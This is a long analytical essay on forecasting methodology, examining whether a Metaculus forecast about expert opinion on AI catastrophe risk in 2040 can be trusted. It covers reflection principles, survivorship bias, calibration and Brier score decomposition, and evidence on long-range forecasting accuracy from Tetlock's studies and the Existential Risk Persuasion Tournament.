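Most philosophers reject Reflection as a general rule, according to Rescorla in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, because the later opinion doesn't always deserve trust. Briggs (2009) sorted the cases where it doesn't into six types in *Distorted Reflection*. In one, you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure that you can fly by flapping your arms. Under Reflection, you should be 99% sure of it now. In another, you may enrol at a university whose professors think people may choose what to believe. You expect its atmosphere to turn you into a believer in God, but your enrolment is no evidence that God exists.

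The opinion on a forecasting platform can shift because its membership changes. By 2040, Metaculus might have attracted thousands of people who joined because AI frightens them, or the frightened members might have got bored and left, and neither would be evidence about AI. People also forget, and a group loses knowledge when its members leave, so the second premise isn't safe either. Briggs describes someone eating spaghetti for dinner who knows that they will later remember only that they have it 10% of the time. They will then be 10% confident that they ate spaghetti that night, but this gives them no reason to be less confident while they are eating it.

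Briggs repairs Reflection by requiring it only of people who are certain that they will respond correctly to true evidence. Nobody is certain of that, but people who are nearly certain should come close to obeying it. In practice this means giving the future judgement less than full weight. Suppose you now put some risk at 2%, and the judges of 2040 will put it at 10%. You think there is a 70% chance that they will have reached that figure through good evidence, and a 30% chance that they will merely be following a fashion, in which case you would stay at 2%. Your estimate on that supposition should be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2%, or 7.6%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that doubts about the judges weaken the argument gradually.

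Bias can also run in the other direction. Carlsmith says someone with a fear of flying shouldn't adopt in advance the fear they will feel on the plane, but he generally trusts his future self more than his present one, because his future self will have seen more. He also points out that people quickly get used to new machines, which could make the forecasters of 2040 too calm.

Concern about AI also changes the risk, because people who fear AI may regulate it and spend money on making it safer. Some worried forecasters have already lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention. This doesn't violate Reflection, provided that everyone sticks to one proposition. The probability that a catastrophe will happen should already allow for whatever people are likely to do about it. The probability that one would happen if nobody did anything can be far higher,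 and people often mean this second probability when they call a risk real.

A verdict of "not significant" in 2040 would be weak evidence against the warnings of the 2020s unless the judges also say what would have happened without them. Suppose AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the risk were ignored and a 2% chance after a determined effort to prevent one. If the effort happens, the judges might correctly report 2%. With a 5% threshold for "significant", they would then judge the risk not significant, even though the danger had been real and the worry useful. Similarly, an engineer who had checked the Y2K repairs could be calm in December 1999 without implying that the repairs had been unnecessary.

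### Only survivors give verdicts

The expected-value rule averages over every possible future, including those in which nobody is left to have an opinion. A poll or a Metaculus question can produce a result only in futures where people survive. The title of Manifold's market on expert opinion in 2100 begins with this explicit condition.

Leaving out the futures in which humanity dies out before 2040 pushes the verdict towards reassurance. If you put the risk of human extinction this century at 10%, with 4 percentage points of that falling before 2040, the remaining risk averages 6 in 96, or 6.25%, across the futures that reach 2040. Perfectly informed survivors would, on average, see less remaining risk than you do now, even if you had made no mistake. They would also tend to underrate the danger they had come through. If you began by thinking two theories equally likely, one giving humanity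 a 20% chance of dying out before 2040 and the other giving it none, survival alone would lower your confidence in the first from 50% to about 44%.

This effect is probably small for the 2040 question, unless there is a substantial chance of extinction within 14 years. A global catastrophe, as Metaculus defines it, could leave 90% of humanity alive, and if AI had killed the rest, the survivors would hardly judge its risk to be below the threshold. But the website might no longer be running to record their judgement. It could also close for commercial reasons, and if it closed because people had lost interest in forecasting AI, a disproportionate share of the missing judgements would have been "no".

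The same selection affects forecasters' incentives. Metaculus users have joked that the best tactic on extinction questions is to enter the lowest possible probability, because no one will be around to deduct points if it is wrong. Few people can care much about their score in 2100, but any scoring system that only survivors can consult has this weakness.

### What 25% today allows

The Metaculus question that the 2040 question links to, about whether AI will be the cause of any global catastrophe, opened in October 2018 and closes in 2100. These are its recorded values, in order of the number of forecasters, which is probably also the order in time. (The 244 may be a count of forecasts and not of people.)

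| Forecasters | Community prediction | Range shown | Date, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 244 | 22% | | |
| 368 | 35% | | September 2024 |
| 380 | 36.9% | 15% to 75% | |
| 384 | 30% | 10% to 66.6% | |
| 410 | 28% | 13% to 54% | |
| 422 | 25% | | October 2025 |
| 468 | 25% | | June 2026 |

The Metaculus figure rose by about 15 points and then lost most of the gain. It fell from 36.9% with 380 forecasters to 30% with 384, so most of that fall probably came from people revising or withdrawing old forecasts. A related Metaculus question has moved further. It asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by at least 95%, and it went from 57% with 230 forecasters to 30% with 309.

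If this linked figure will decide the 2040 question, the chance of a yes depends on how the figure might move from today's 25%. If we treat the community as one coherent forecaster, its later probability can take any value from 0 to 1, but the average over all the possibilities must be 0.25.

Start with a bar of 5% and let q be the chance of standing at 5% or more later. When the later figure is above the bar, it can be at most 1. When it is below, it is less than 0.05. The average therefore can't exceed q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.05. For that to reach 0.25, q must be at least

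(0.25 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05),

or about 21%. The extreme case is a forecaster who expects near-certainty about AI with a 21% chance and a figure just under 5% otherwise.

The chance that the later figure is at least 50% has a ceiling. If that chance is q, those cases alone contribute at least 0.5 × q to the average of 0.25, so q can be at most 0.25/0.5, or 50%. It reaches that limit when the later figure is equally likely to be 50% or zero.

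Between these limits, the chance of reaching a given bar depends on how far the forecaster expects their estimate to move. One convenient assumption is that the chance that the later estimate will be x or more is (1 − x)³, which spreads the possible estimates widely and gives them an average of 25%. The last column of the next table uses this assumption. All the bars are illustrations, because the real bar is unknown.

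| Bar | Lowest coherent chance of a yes | Highest coherent chance | Chance under the wide spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 100% | 97% |
| 5% | 21% | 100% | 86% |
| 20% | 6% | 100% | 51% |
| 30% | 0% | 83% | 34% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 13% |

A forecast of 85% is coherent for any bar up to about 29%, but no higher. No bar in the table requires that forecast. The match at 5% is a coincidence of the assumption, but it shows that someone can forecast 85% without being very confident about AI.

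When the bar for "significant" is low, learning more about the risk makes a yes less likely. If the bar is 5% and a forecaster now puts the risk at 25%, expecting to learn nothing by 2040 means expecting to stay at 25%, which makes a yes certain. A forecaster with the same estimate who expects the question to be completely settled by then must give a 75% chance that the estimate will fall to zero, so the chance of a yes is only 25%. Someone who gives an 85% chance of a yes with a low bar is therefore partly predicting that the danger will remain unresolved.

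Two features of the real question loosen these limits. The first is that the 25% is conditional on a catastrophe, and the expected-value rule doesn't hold for a conditional probability when the condition becomes more or less likely. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 6% from AI and 18% from everything else, so AI's share is 6 in 24, or 25%. Tomorrow, with equal chances, either a peace treaty will cut the other risks to 6% or a crisis will raise them to 30%, and the AI risk won't change. AI's share will then be 6 in 12 (50%) or 6 in 36 (16.7%). The expected share is the average of these, about 33%, which is 8 points above today's even though none of the news is about AI. For the same reason, the fall from 36.9% to 25% doesn't prove that forecasters became less worried about AI, since they may have become more worried about something else.

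The other complication is that a crowd's median forecast can have a predictable rise ahead of it, even when every member is coherent and nobody joins or leaves. Suppose three people are at 22%, 25% and 60%, so the median is 25%. They agree that an AI safety test has a 50% chance of success but disagree about what success would mean. The first will move to 4% if it succeeds and 40% if it fails. The second thinks success would show that AI is dangerously capable, and will move to 40% if it succeeds and 10% if it fails. The third will stay at 60%. Each person's expected figure equals their present one, as it should for a single coherent forecaster, but the median will rise to 40% whether the test succeeds or fails. Changes of membership can also make a community prediction move predictably.

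### Can forecasters push their own verdict?

If the linked forecast decides the 2040 question, a user who put 95% on yes could raise their own forecast on the linked question in December 2039 and ask friends to do the same.

How well this would work depends on how far the community prediction is from the bar. When Metaculus showed 28% with 410 forecasters, about a quarter of the forecasts were probably at or below 13%. If all forecasts had equal weight, it would take about 205 newcomers, all forecasting below 13%, to lower the median to that level. Recent forecasts get extra weight, so fewer would be enough, but it would still take a large coordinated group. A bar of 5% would require an even larger one. If the community prediction were within a percentage point or two of the bar, a handful of people might be able to move it across.

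Forecasters are usually deterred from entering false forecasts because they lose points for them. This deterrent hardly applies to the linked question, since a user who enters a false figure in 2039 may not be penalised until 2100. If no catastrophe occurs, the question presumably ends void and there is no penalty. In October 2024, Metaculus put the chance that the population would fall by 10% within some five-year period before 2100 at only 30%. The 2040 question, by contrast, is due to be scored within months of closing.

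Honest users could produce a similar effect by accident. Suppose they see the 85%, reason that well-informed people will be worried in 2040, and raise their own estimates of the danger. The linked forecast then goes up, which makes a yes more likely and pushes the 85% higher. The next reader sees an apparently stronger reason to worry, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Anyone who uses the 85% as evidence of danger needs to know how many of the forecasters behind it relied on evidence about AI and how many relied on each other's forecasts.

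## What calibration means and how it is measured

The 85% would deserve more trust if the people behind it had a record of good calibration. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the classic exact definition: of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance, 30% happen in the long run. The same must hold for every other probability the forecaster uses, so that

P(event happens | forecast = p) = p.

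Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts and is easily confused with confidence, discrimination and accuracy. Confidence is how close the probabilities are to 0% or 100%. A forecaster is overconfident if, say, only 70% of the events they gave an 85% chance happen, and underconfident if 95% of them do. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't. Accuracy is how close the forecasts are to the outcomes overall, and it depends on both calibration and discrimination.

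### Calibrated but uninformative

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 of those forecasts comes true. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five wins, which is 20% and not 10%, so this forecaster looks worse calibrated despite having told us far more. (The comparison is a little harsh, since with five forecasts the share that comes true can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on.)

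The same trick works on opinion questions. If a majority in one month's poll is still a majority in the next month's 95% of the time, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by answering 95% to every such question, without knowing which majorities are about to disappear. A good calibration record on whether majorities will last may show only that the forecaster knew the base rate.

Evaluators usually check calibration by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities and plotting the share of events that happened in each group against the group's average forecast. The result is called a calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal, where events forecast at 20% happen 20% of the time. Wide groups can hide errors that cancel out, while narrow groups contain so few forecasts that chance scatters the points.

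Le (2026) drew calibration curves for Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events, in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 75 cents can be read as a 75% probability. Le estimates that political events at that price happened about 89% of the time, meaning the prices were underconfident, and that weather events happened about 69% of the time, meaning the prices were overconfident.

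### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score measures accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)².

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If you believe an event has an 85% chance, you can expect a score of 0.1275 by saying so, but 0.15 by claiming to be certain it will happen. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% gives no such incentive, because forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same.

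The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It differs mainly in how it treats near-certain forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that its penalty has no limit. Someone who gives 99.9% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than the 0.980 for a forecast of 99%. The logarithmic scores for those forecasts are −6.9 and −4.6, and a forecast of 100% would score minus infinity.

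In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the formula, which in plain terms is

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome variance.

Statisticians usually call calibration error "reliability" and discrimination "resolution." For example, a forecaster might answer 100 questions about public opinion using only two probabilities.

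| Forecast | Questions | Happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| 20% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 57 | 57% |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the share that happened:

0.5 × (0.85 − 0.84)² + 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.30)² = 0.00505.

Nearly all of it comes from the 20% forecasts. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of 57%:

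0.5 × (0.84 − 0.57)² + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.57)² = 0.0729.

The outcome variance is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.2451. It depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen. The Brier score is therefore 0.00505 − 0.0729 + 0.2451 = 0.17725.

Someone who had given 57% to all 100 questions would have had no calibration error, no discrimination and a Brier score of 0.2451. The imperfectly calibrated forecaster did much better. If that forecaster had said 99% instead of 85%, discrimination would have stayed the same and 77 forecasts would still have been on the right side of 50%, but the calibration error would have more than tripled, to 0.01625.

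Good discrimination can't make up for every calibration error, though. In an artificial example from Siegert, events have true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%, each equally common. A forecaster states these probabilities correctly, except for saying 100% when the true probability is 55%. That exaggeration makes the calibration error (0.034) larger than the discrimination (0.029), so always saying 30%, the average, would have scored better.

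Kalshi's prices show that better calibration doesn't always mean a better Brier score. Le found a calibration error of 0.024 for politics and 0.001 or less for every other subject. Politics still had the best Brier score, 0.119, because its prices discriminated best between events that happened and events that didn't. Sports prices were almost perfectly calibrated but had the worst Brier score, 0.185.

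Brier scores are hard to compare between sets of questions with different base rates. As Paleka and colleagues point out, someone who always states the correct base rate b can expect a score of b × (1 − b), which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time but only 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster might therefore score 0.05 on whether AI will become the public's top concern next month without any skill.

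Chance also inflates the calibration error in small samples. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the 100 forecasts in the table would show an average error of about 0.0029, because the share of events that happen rarely matches the forecast probability exactly. Siegert gives a correction, due to Ferro and Fricker, that reduces the error from 0.00505 to about 0.0015. The 15 yeses among the 20% forecasts may also be due to chance. If those events were independent and each had a 20% chance, 15 or more would happen about 6% of the time.

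### One answer in 2040

The single answer in 2040 can't settle whether the 85% on Metaculus was calibrated, because one result can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. If the answer is yes, the 85% will get a Brier score of 0.0225, and the earlier figure of 74% would have scored 0.0676. If the answer is no, 85% will score 0.7225 and 74% would have scored 0.5476. After a yes, 99% would have scored better than either, but that wouldn't show that 99% was the right number.

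Even after a wait of more than 21 years, the answer will be weak evidence about which probability was right. Someone who thinks in advance that 85% and 74% are equally likely to be right should put a 53% chance on the higher figure after a yes, and a 63% chance on the lower one after a no.

Forecasters' confidence in their own calibration doesn't help us tell whether they are calibrated. Dawid proved that people who revise their probabilities coherently as results come in must expect to be well calibrated, whether or not their beliefs about the world are any good. He considered this damaging to the idea that coherence is all we can ask of a forecaster.

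### How many questions a test needs

A useful test has to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one whose 85% events really happen only 70% of the time. The usual standards are a 5% chance of wrongly failing the calibrated forecaster and an 80% chance of catching the overconfident one. Under the normal approximation, the number of independent questions required is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.85 − 0.70)]²,

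or about 52. The forecaster must have given about 85% to all of them, so answers to other questions at 20% or 50% don't count. Smaller errors take far more questions to detect. Telling 85% from 74% takes about 94, and telling 85% from 80% takes about 430.

These numbers assume that the questions are independent, but opinion questions about AI are not. In one list of questions on Manifold, the probability was 86% that polling would show that people see AI as a threat before 2030, 56% that Americans would see AI as a greater existential risk than climate change by the end of 2028, and 66% that a serious AI incident would cause a severe public backlash by 2040. A single AI disaster could make all three resolve yes, and most could resolve no after a long period without a serious incident.

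If every pair of questions has a correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much information on the average hit rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 50 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 50/10.8, or about 4.6. Writing more questions barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 in this case. To match 52 independent questions, the correlation would have to be below 0.02, however many questions there were. The 0.2 is an assumption, and the true correlation may be higher or lower, but a value below 0.02 seems implausible for questions that all depend on how worried people are about AI.

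In a hypothetical case where the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, a forecaster gives 85% to each of 50 questions about whether concern over AI will persist. There is an 80% chance that AI stays in the news, in which case each question has a 93% chance of a yes. Otherwise interest fades, and each has a 53% chance. The average is 85%, so every forecast is correct. But the forecaster will rarely see the 42 or 43 yeses that would look well calibrated. If AI stays in the news, there will typically be 46 or 47, and the forecaster will seem slightly underconfident. If interest fades, there will typically be 26 or 27, and the forecaster will seem badly overconfident.

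*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that coherent forecasters who learn every previous outcome before each new forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. A weather forecaster gets feedback the next morning, but people who forecast 50 opinion questions for 2040 will get all their answers together, when it is too late to adjust.

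Correlation between questions also makes the best forecasting records harder to trust. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2024 who answers dozens of questions about American politics in 2025 as if one party were certain to win the presidential election. If that party wins, this forecaster will probably beat everyone who allowed for both results. Similarly, the top-ranked forecaster on a set of AI opinion questions may owe that rank to one correct guess, that AI would stay in the news.

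Researchers don't always allow for this. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting systems, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this could make differences between systems look more certain than they are. Le allowed for it by grouping trades on the same event. This made his standard errors roughly 50 times larger, because millions of political trades concerned only about 850 events.

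### Can calibration on other questions be trusted?

Hardly anyone has a record of forecasting opinion 14 years ahead, let alone 52 independent forecasts of that kind, so a case for trusting the 85% has to rely on records from other questions. Combining different kinds of question can make a forecaster look calibrated when they aren't calibrated on either kind. Suppose a forecaster gives 85% to 50 election questions, of which 49 happen, and to 50 opinion questions, of which 36 happen. Overall, 85 of the 100 events happen, which matches the forecasts exactly, but the rate is 98% for the election questions and 72% for the opinion questions.

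Something similar happened in Le's data. He measures the distortion in prices with a number b. The true odds are the stated odds raised to the power b (ignoring any general tilt towards yes or no), so prices are calibrated when b is 1. For political contracts a week before they end, b is about 1.83, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of about 83%. Between one and three hours before they end, b is 0.93, apparently close to perfect. But that figure combines Electoral College contracts, where b is 1.81, with others that erred in the opposite direction.

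There is a reasonable case that calibration transfers between subjects. Part of it is the general skill of turning doubt into a suitable number, and a person who has learned not to say 95% about elections may be equally careful about opinion polls. Le cites the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, as evidence that well-organised teams can be strongly calibrated. He also found the underconfidence in political prices on Polymarket, an exchange with different rules and anonymous traders, so this pattern at least carried over from one crowd to another. Some of the effect of horizon was also common to different subjects, with the average b rising from 0.99 in the final hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead.

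The case against such a correction is stronger for a question as unusual as the one about 2040. Le's model predicted b fairly well when he left out one combination of subject, horizon and trade size at a time, but poorly when he left out a whole subject. Correcting the 85% with his figures would first require choosing a subject. For horizons of more than a month, b is 1.73 for politics, which would turn 85% into 95%, and 0.96 for entertainment, which would turn it into 84%. A question about what forecasters will think of AI belongs to neither subject. His Kalshi data also run only from July 2021 to December 2025, so they include no horizon longer than four and a half years.

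The accuracy of Metaculus forecasts also varies by subject. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an analysis of data from March 2023, found an average Brier score of 0.151 for all questions and 0.230 for AI questions. Always forecasting the average outcome of the AI questions would have scored 0.232. Of the 17 factors the analysis examined, such as the number of forecasters, nine had opposite associations with scores for AI questions and for questions in general. Only 33 AI questions had a score, so many of these differences may be noise. Metaculus rejected the claim that its AI forecasts were near chance and reported that they clearly beat naive baselines. Even so, a good score across all questions doesn't establish that the forecasts on AI are good.

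An error too small to notice in one-year forecasts can also become large over 14 years. Suppose a forecaster believes that a widely held judgement has a 1% chance of lapsing in any year, when the true chance is 3%. The forecaster will give it a 99% chance of lasting one year when the right figure is 97%, and it would take nearly 300 independent questions to detect the difference. The forecaster will give it an 87% chance (0.99^14) of lasting 14 years, when the right figure is 65% (0.97^14).

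One-year records are more useful for identifying forecasters we shouldn't trust about 2040 than for identifying those we should. If a group is badly overconfident about next year's polls, we have little reason to trust its figure for 2040. But a group can be well calibrated on those polls and still make the kind of error that matters most in a 14-year forecast.

### False calibration

The selection of questions can also make a record look better than it should. Forecasters on most platforms choose which questions to answer, and the platforms' users choose what to ask. Paleka and colleagues note that a large share of Polymarket's questions are about sports and cryptocurrency, and that about half of the 6,402 questions in one version of *ForecastBench* came from a single database of armed conflicts. A forecaster could be well calibrated on such a collection overall but poorly calibrated on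 the few opinion questions in it.

Questions that can resolve before their deadline cause a less obvious bias. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 parliaments a 30% chance of passing a law on catastrophic AI risk by 2040, and exactly 30 will pass one. If 12 have done so by 2030, those 12 questions have resolved yes and the other 88 are still open. If only the resolved questions are scored in 2030, the events the forecaster put at 30% will appear to have happened every time. The bias is reversed for questions about whether something will continue without interruption, because only the failures resolve early. A mixture of the two kinds could easily look calibrated by accident. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way.

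People who study past warnings often start from the famous cases, which creates another distortion. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a supermarket manager who looks only at items that sold nothing on a given day. Every forecast above zero for those items will seem too high, and none can seem too low, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. In the table of 100 opinion questions, the 57 events that happened had an average forecast of 68%, so a critic who looked only at those would say the forecasts were too low. A historian who collects warnings that society eventually accepted will likewise find that most contemporaries gave acceptance too low a probability. Tichy recommends grouping cases by what people forecast and then checking what happened.

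Void questions disappear from the record. Le counts only contracts with a definite yes or no, which excludes about 6% of political contracts past their closing date but only 0.5% of weather contracts. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, which plots Metaculus's scores, also omits questions that ended ambiguously. Leaving them out does little harm if questions become void at random, but opinion questions probably don't. Pollsters stop asking about a subject when the public loses interest, which is when a forecast of continued concern would have failed. Suppose a forecaster gives 85% to each of 100 such forecasts, and 70 hold while 30 fail. If 18 of the failures become void because the poll no longer exists, the record will show 70 out of 82, or 85%.

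A change in poll wording can have the same effect without removing any forecasting questions. In the experiment by Yeager and colleagues, 1% of Americans named global warming or the environment under one wording and 25% did under another. Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance that concern about AI will stay above its present level in each of 30 countries. Concern then falls in most of them, but the polling company switches from asking about threats "today" to threats "in the future", and the measured level rises in 26. The forecaster was wrong about opinion in most countries but has a hit rate of 87%. The company could prevent this by putting each wording to a random half of its sample for a year, which would show how much of the rise came from the new wording. Resolution criteria can't make the company do this. They can void the forecasting question if the wording changes, but then the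 failed forecasts are again left out of the hit rate.

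## How accurate forecasts are over five years or more

A long-range forecast can't be tested until the period it covers has passed, so few tests exist. The most informative one ran from 1988 to 2022 and covered forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders.

### Bombs and borders

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting probabilities from political experts in the 1980s. Most of his questions covered five years or less, but he asked 13 people some longer-range questions in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last 25-year period ended, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

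Participants estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, including Pakistan, Iran and Brazil, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes, such as a secession from Canada or a new border between Russia and Ukraine. They spent only about a minute on each country. People who worked on the subject counted as specialists, and the others, also highly educated, counted as generalists.

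The table compares their Brier scores with those of an imaginary forecaster who gives every case the true base rate for the period. Nobody could have known those rates in advance, so this is a demanding benchmark.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Benchmark | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
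| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists easily beat the benchmark over 10 and 25 years. Their 25-year forecasts averaged 72% for countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% for the rest, compared with 52% and 13% for generalists. On border changes, specialists had no advantage. Their forecasts for the changes that happened within 25 years averaged 37%, slightly lower than the generalists' 41%.

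All the scores get worse with time, partly because more changes have had time to happen, which raises the outcome variance. It is fairer to ask by how much people beat the benchmark. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the benchmark's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists' advantage shrank from about two thirds at ten years to about half at 25. (These fractions are approximate, because the published scores are rounded.)

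Calibration looks excellent over all horizons together, but this is weak evidence about forecasts near 85%. No group had a calibration error above 0.003, or a typical gap of about five percentage points between forecasts and frequencies. However, participants could answer only in steps of ten points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so most of the good calibration comes from correctly ruling things out.

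The nuclear result also depends on very few events. Each of the 126 cases is a combination of candidate, starting year and horizon, and ten of them were changes. All ten involve India, Pakistan or North Korea, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within weeks. The statistical comparison of specialists with generalists treats the 126 cases as independent, which probably makes the specialists' advantage look more certain than it is.

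Tetlock and his co-authors deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Specialists on nuclear proliferation did better even without the cases a sceptic might call easy, such as Sweden. This held when Tetlock and his colleagues counted only the three countries that tested weapons, and when they added near misses such as Iran. Easy questions therefore don't explain the specialists' advantage, but proliferation may have been unusually predictable in that quarter-century.

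### Adjusting for a longer wait

Border forecasts resemble the 2040 question because most borders stay where they are. A prediction in 1997 that nothing on the list would change would have been right in 87% of cases after ten years and 77% after 25. But at 25 years, that prediction had a Brier score of 0.23, where lower is better, compared with 0.15 for the participants, so thinking about individual cases helped.

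Participants did less well at adjusting their forecasts for longer periods. If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance of a change over five years becomes 19% over ten (1 − 0.9^2) and 41% over 25 (1 − 0.9^5). Most participants who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their figure by less than this for the longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people stay too close to their first number, though they mention that the true risk may not be constant.

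The same mistake would make forecasters overestimate the chance that a judgement will last. Someone who is 90% sure that a judgement will last five years should be only about 74% sure that it will last 14 years without a break (0.9^2.8), if the risk of a lapse is constant. Lowering the 90% to 85% would be too small an adjustment. The correction is smaller if a judgement that lapses and returns before 2040 still counts.

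The 34 participants of 1997 also forecast the chance of nuclear war within 10 and 25 years. For the ten-year period, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% and generalists 13%. No war broke out, so the specialists, who gave the lower probability, have the better score, but this ranking rests on a single outcome. If a war had broken out in those ten years, the specialists' average Brier score across the two forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

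### Old predictions without probabilities

Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence of long-range accuracy in predictions from the 1960s and 1970s, whose dates have already passed. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust its own ten-year forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises.

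Vague wording was one reason. A 1964 forecast predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. A reviewer could date its arrival to different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1983 forecast predicted that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" by 2000, but did not say how many farms would be significant.

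Even precise predictions can be difficult to check. One made in 1967 was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Researchers commissioned by Open Philanthropy found two sources for the true figure, but these disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 or over. A forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 had a similar problem, and checking it also required deciding what counts as a city.

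When predictions are vague, the score depends on how the reviewer judges them. Suppose that, out of 100 old predictions, 40 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 30 are vague. A reviewer who counts the vague predictions as right would report a success rate of 70%, one who counts them as wrong would report 40%, and one who leaves them out would report 57%.

Those percentages don't show whether the forecasters were calibrated, because most of the forecasters gave no probabilities. It is also usually impossible to tell how hard the predictions were, because nobody recorded what an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time. Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters often had little reason to be careful. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check whether the forecasts were right.

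Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, gave a more favourable verdict in his 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. The two verdicts are compatible, because futurists can be right fairly often and still leave too little information for anyone to measure how accurate they were.

### Five years out on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids most of these problems because its forecasters state probabilities and accept written resolution criteria. But it opened in 2015, so no forecast on the site can be 14 years old before 2029.

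Metaculus also has little data on forecasts made five years ahead. Vasco Grilo found only eight questions for which he could calculate a Brier score five years before the question resolved. His count is undated, but it came after his analysis *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, which used data from March 2023. Questions that opened between 2018 and 2021 have since had time to reach five years, so the number should now be higher, but nobody seems to have published a new count.

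Eight questions are far too few to distinguish a calibrated crowd from one that gives 85% to events that happen only 70% of the time. That takes about 52. If the community had given 85% to all eight, the most likely number of yeses would be seven if it were calibrated and six if it were overconfident.

A forecast's score depends heavily on when in a question's life it is taken, so Metaculus's much larger general record doesn't make up for the lack of long-range scores. Suppose a question is open for six years, the community prediction is 60% until the last month and then climbs to 98%, and the answer is yes. The forecast at closing gets a Brier score of 0.0004, the forecast from five years earlier gets 0.16, and an average over the six years falls in between. Judging the 85% for 2040 by Metaculus's record requires scores for forecasts made many years before the answer, and very few of those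 exist.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament should eventually provide a better test of long-range accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts, then discussed them in teams. FRI offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. For questions too distant to score, it paid participants partly for predicting one another's answers.

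In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert ended with a 20% estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been unusually interested in these risks. The institute plans to compare the participants' accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would show directly whether people who forecast accurately over two years also do so over 28.

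By mid-2025, only 38 of the 172 questions had answers, all with horizons of about three years or less. FRI scored the forecasts on these questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The scores are still useful here because they test whether short-run accuracy can help us choose between people who disagree about the long run.

Experts did better on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results of three language model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

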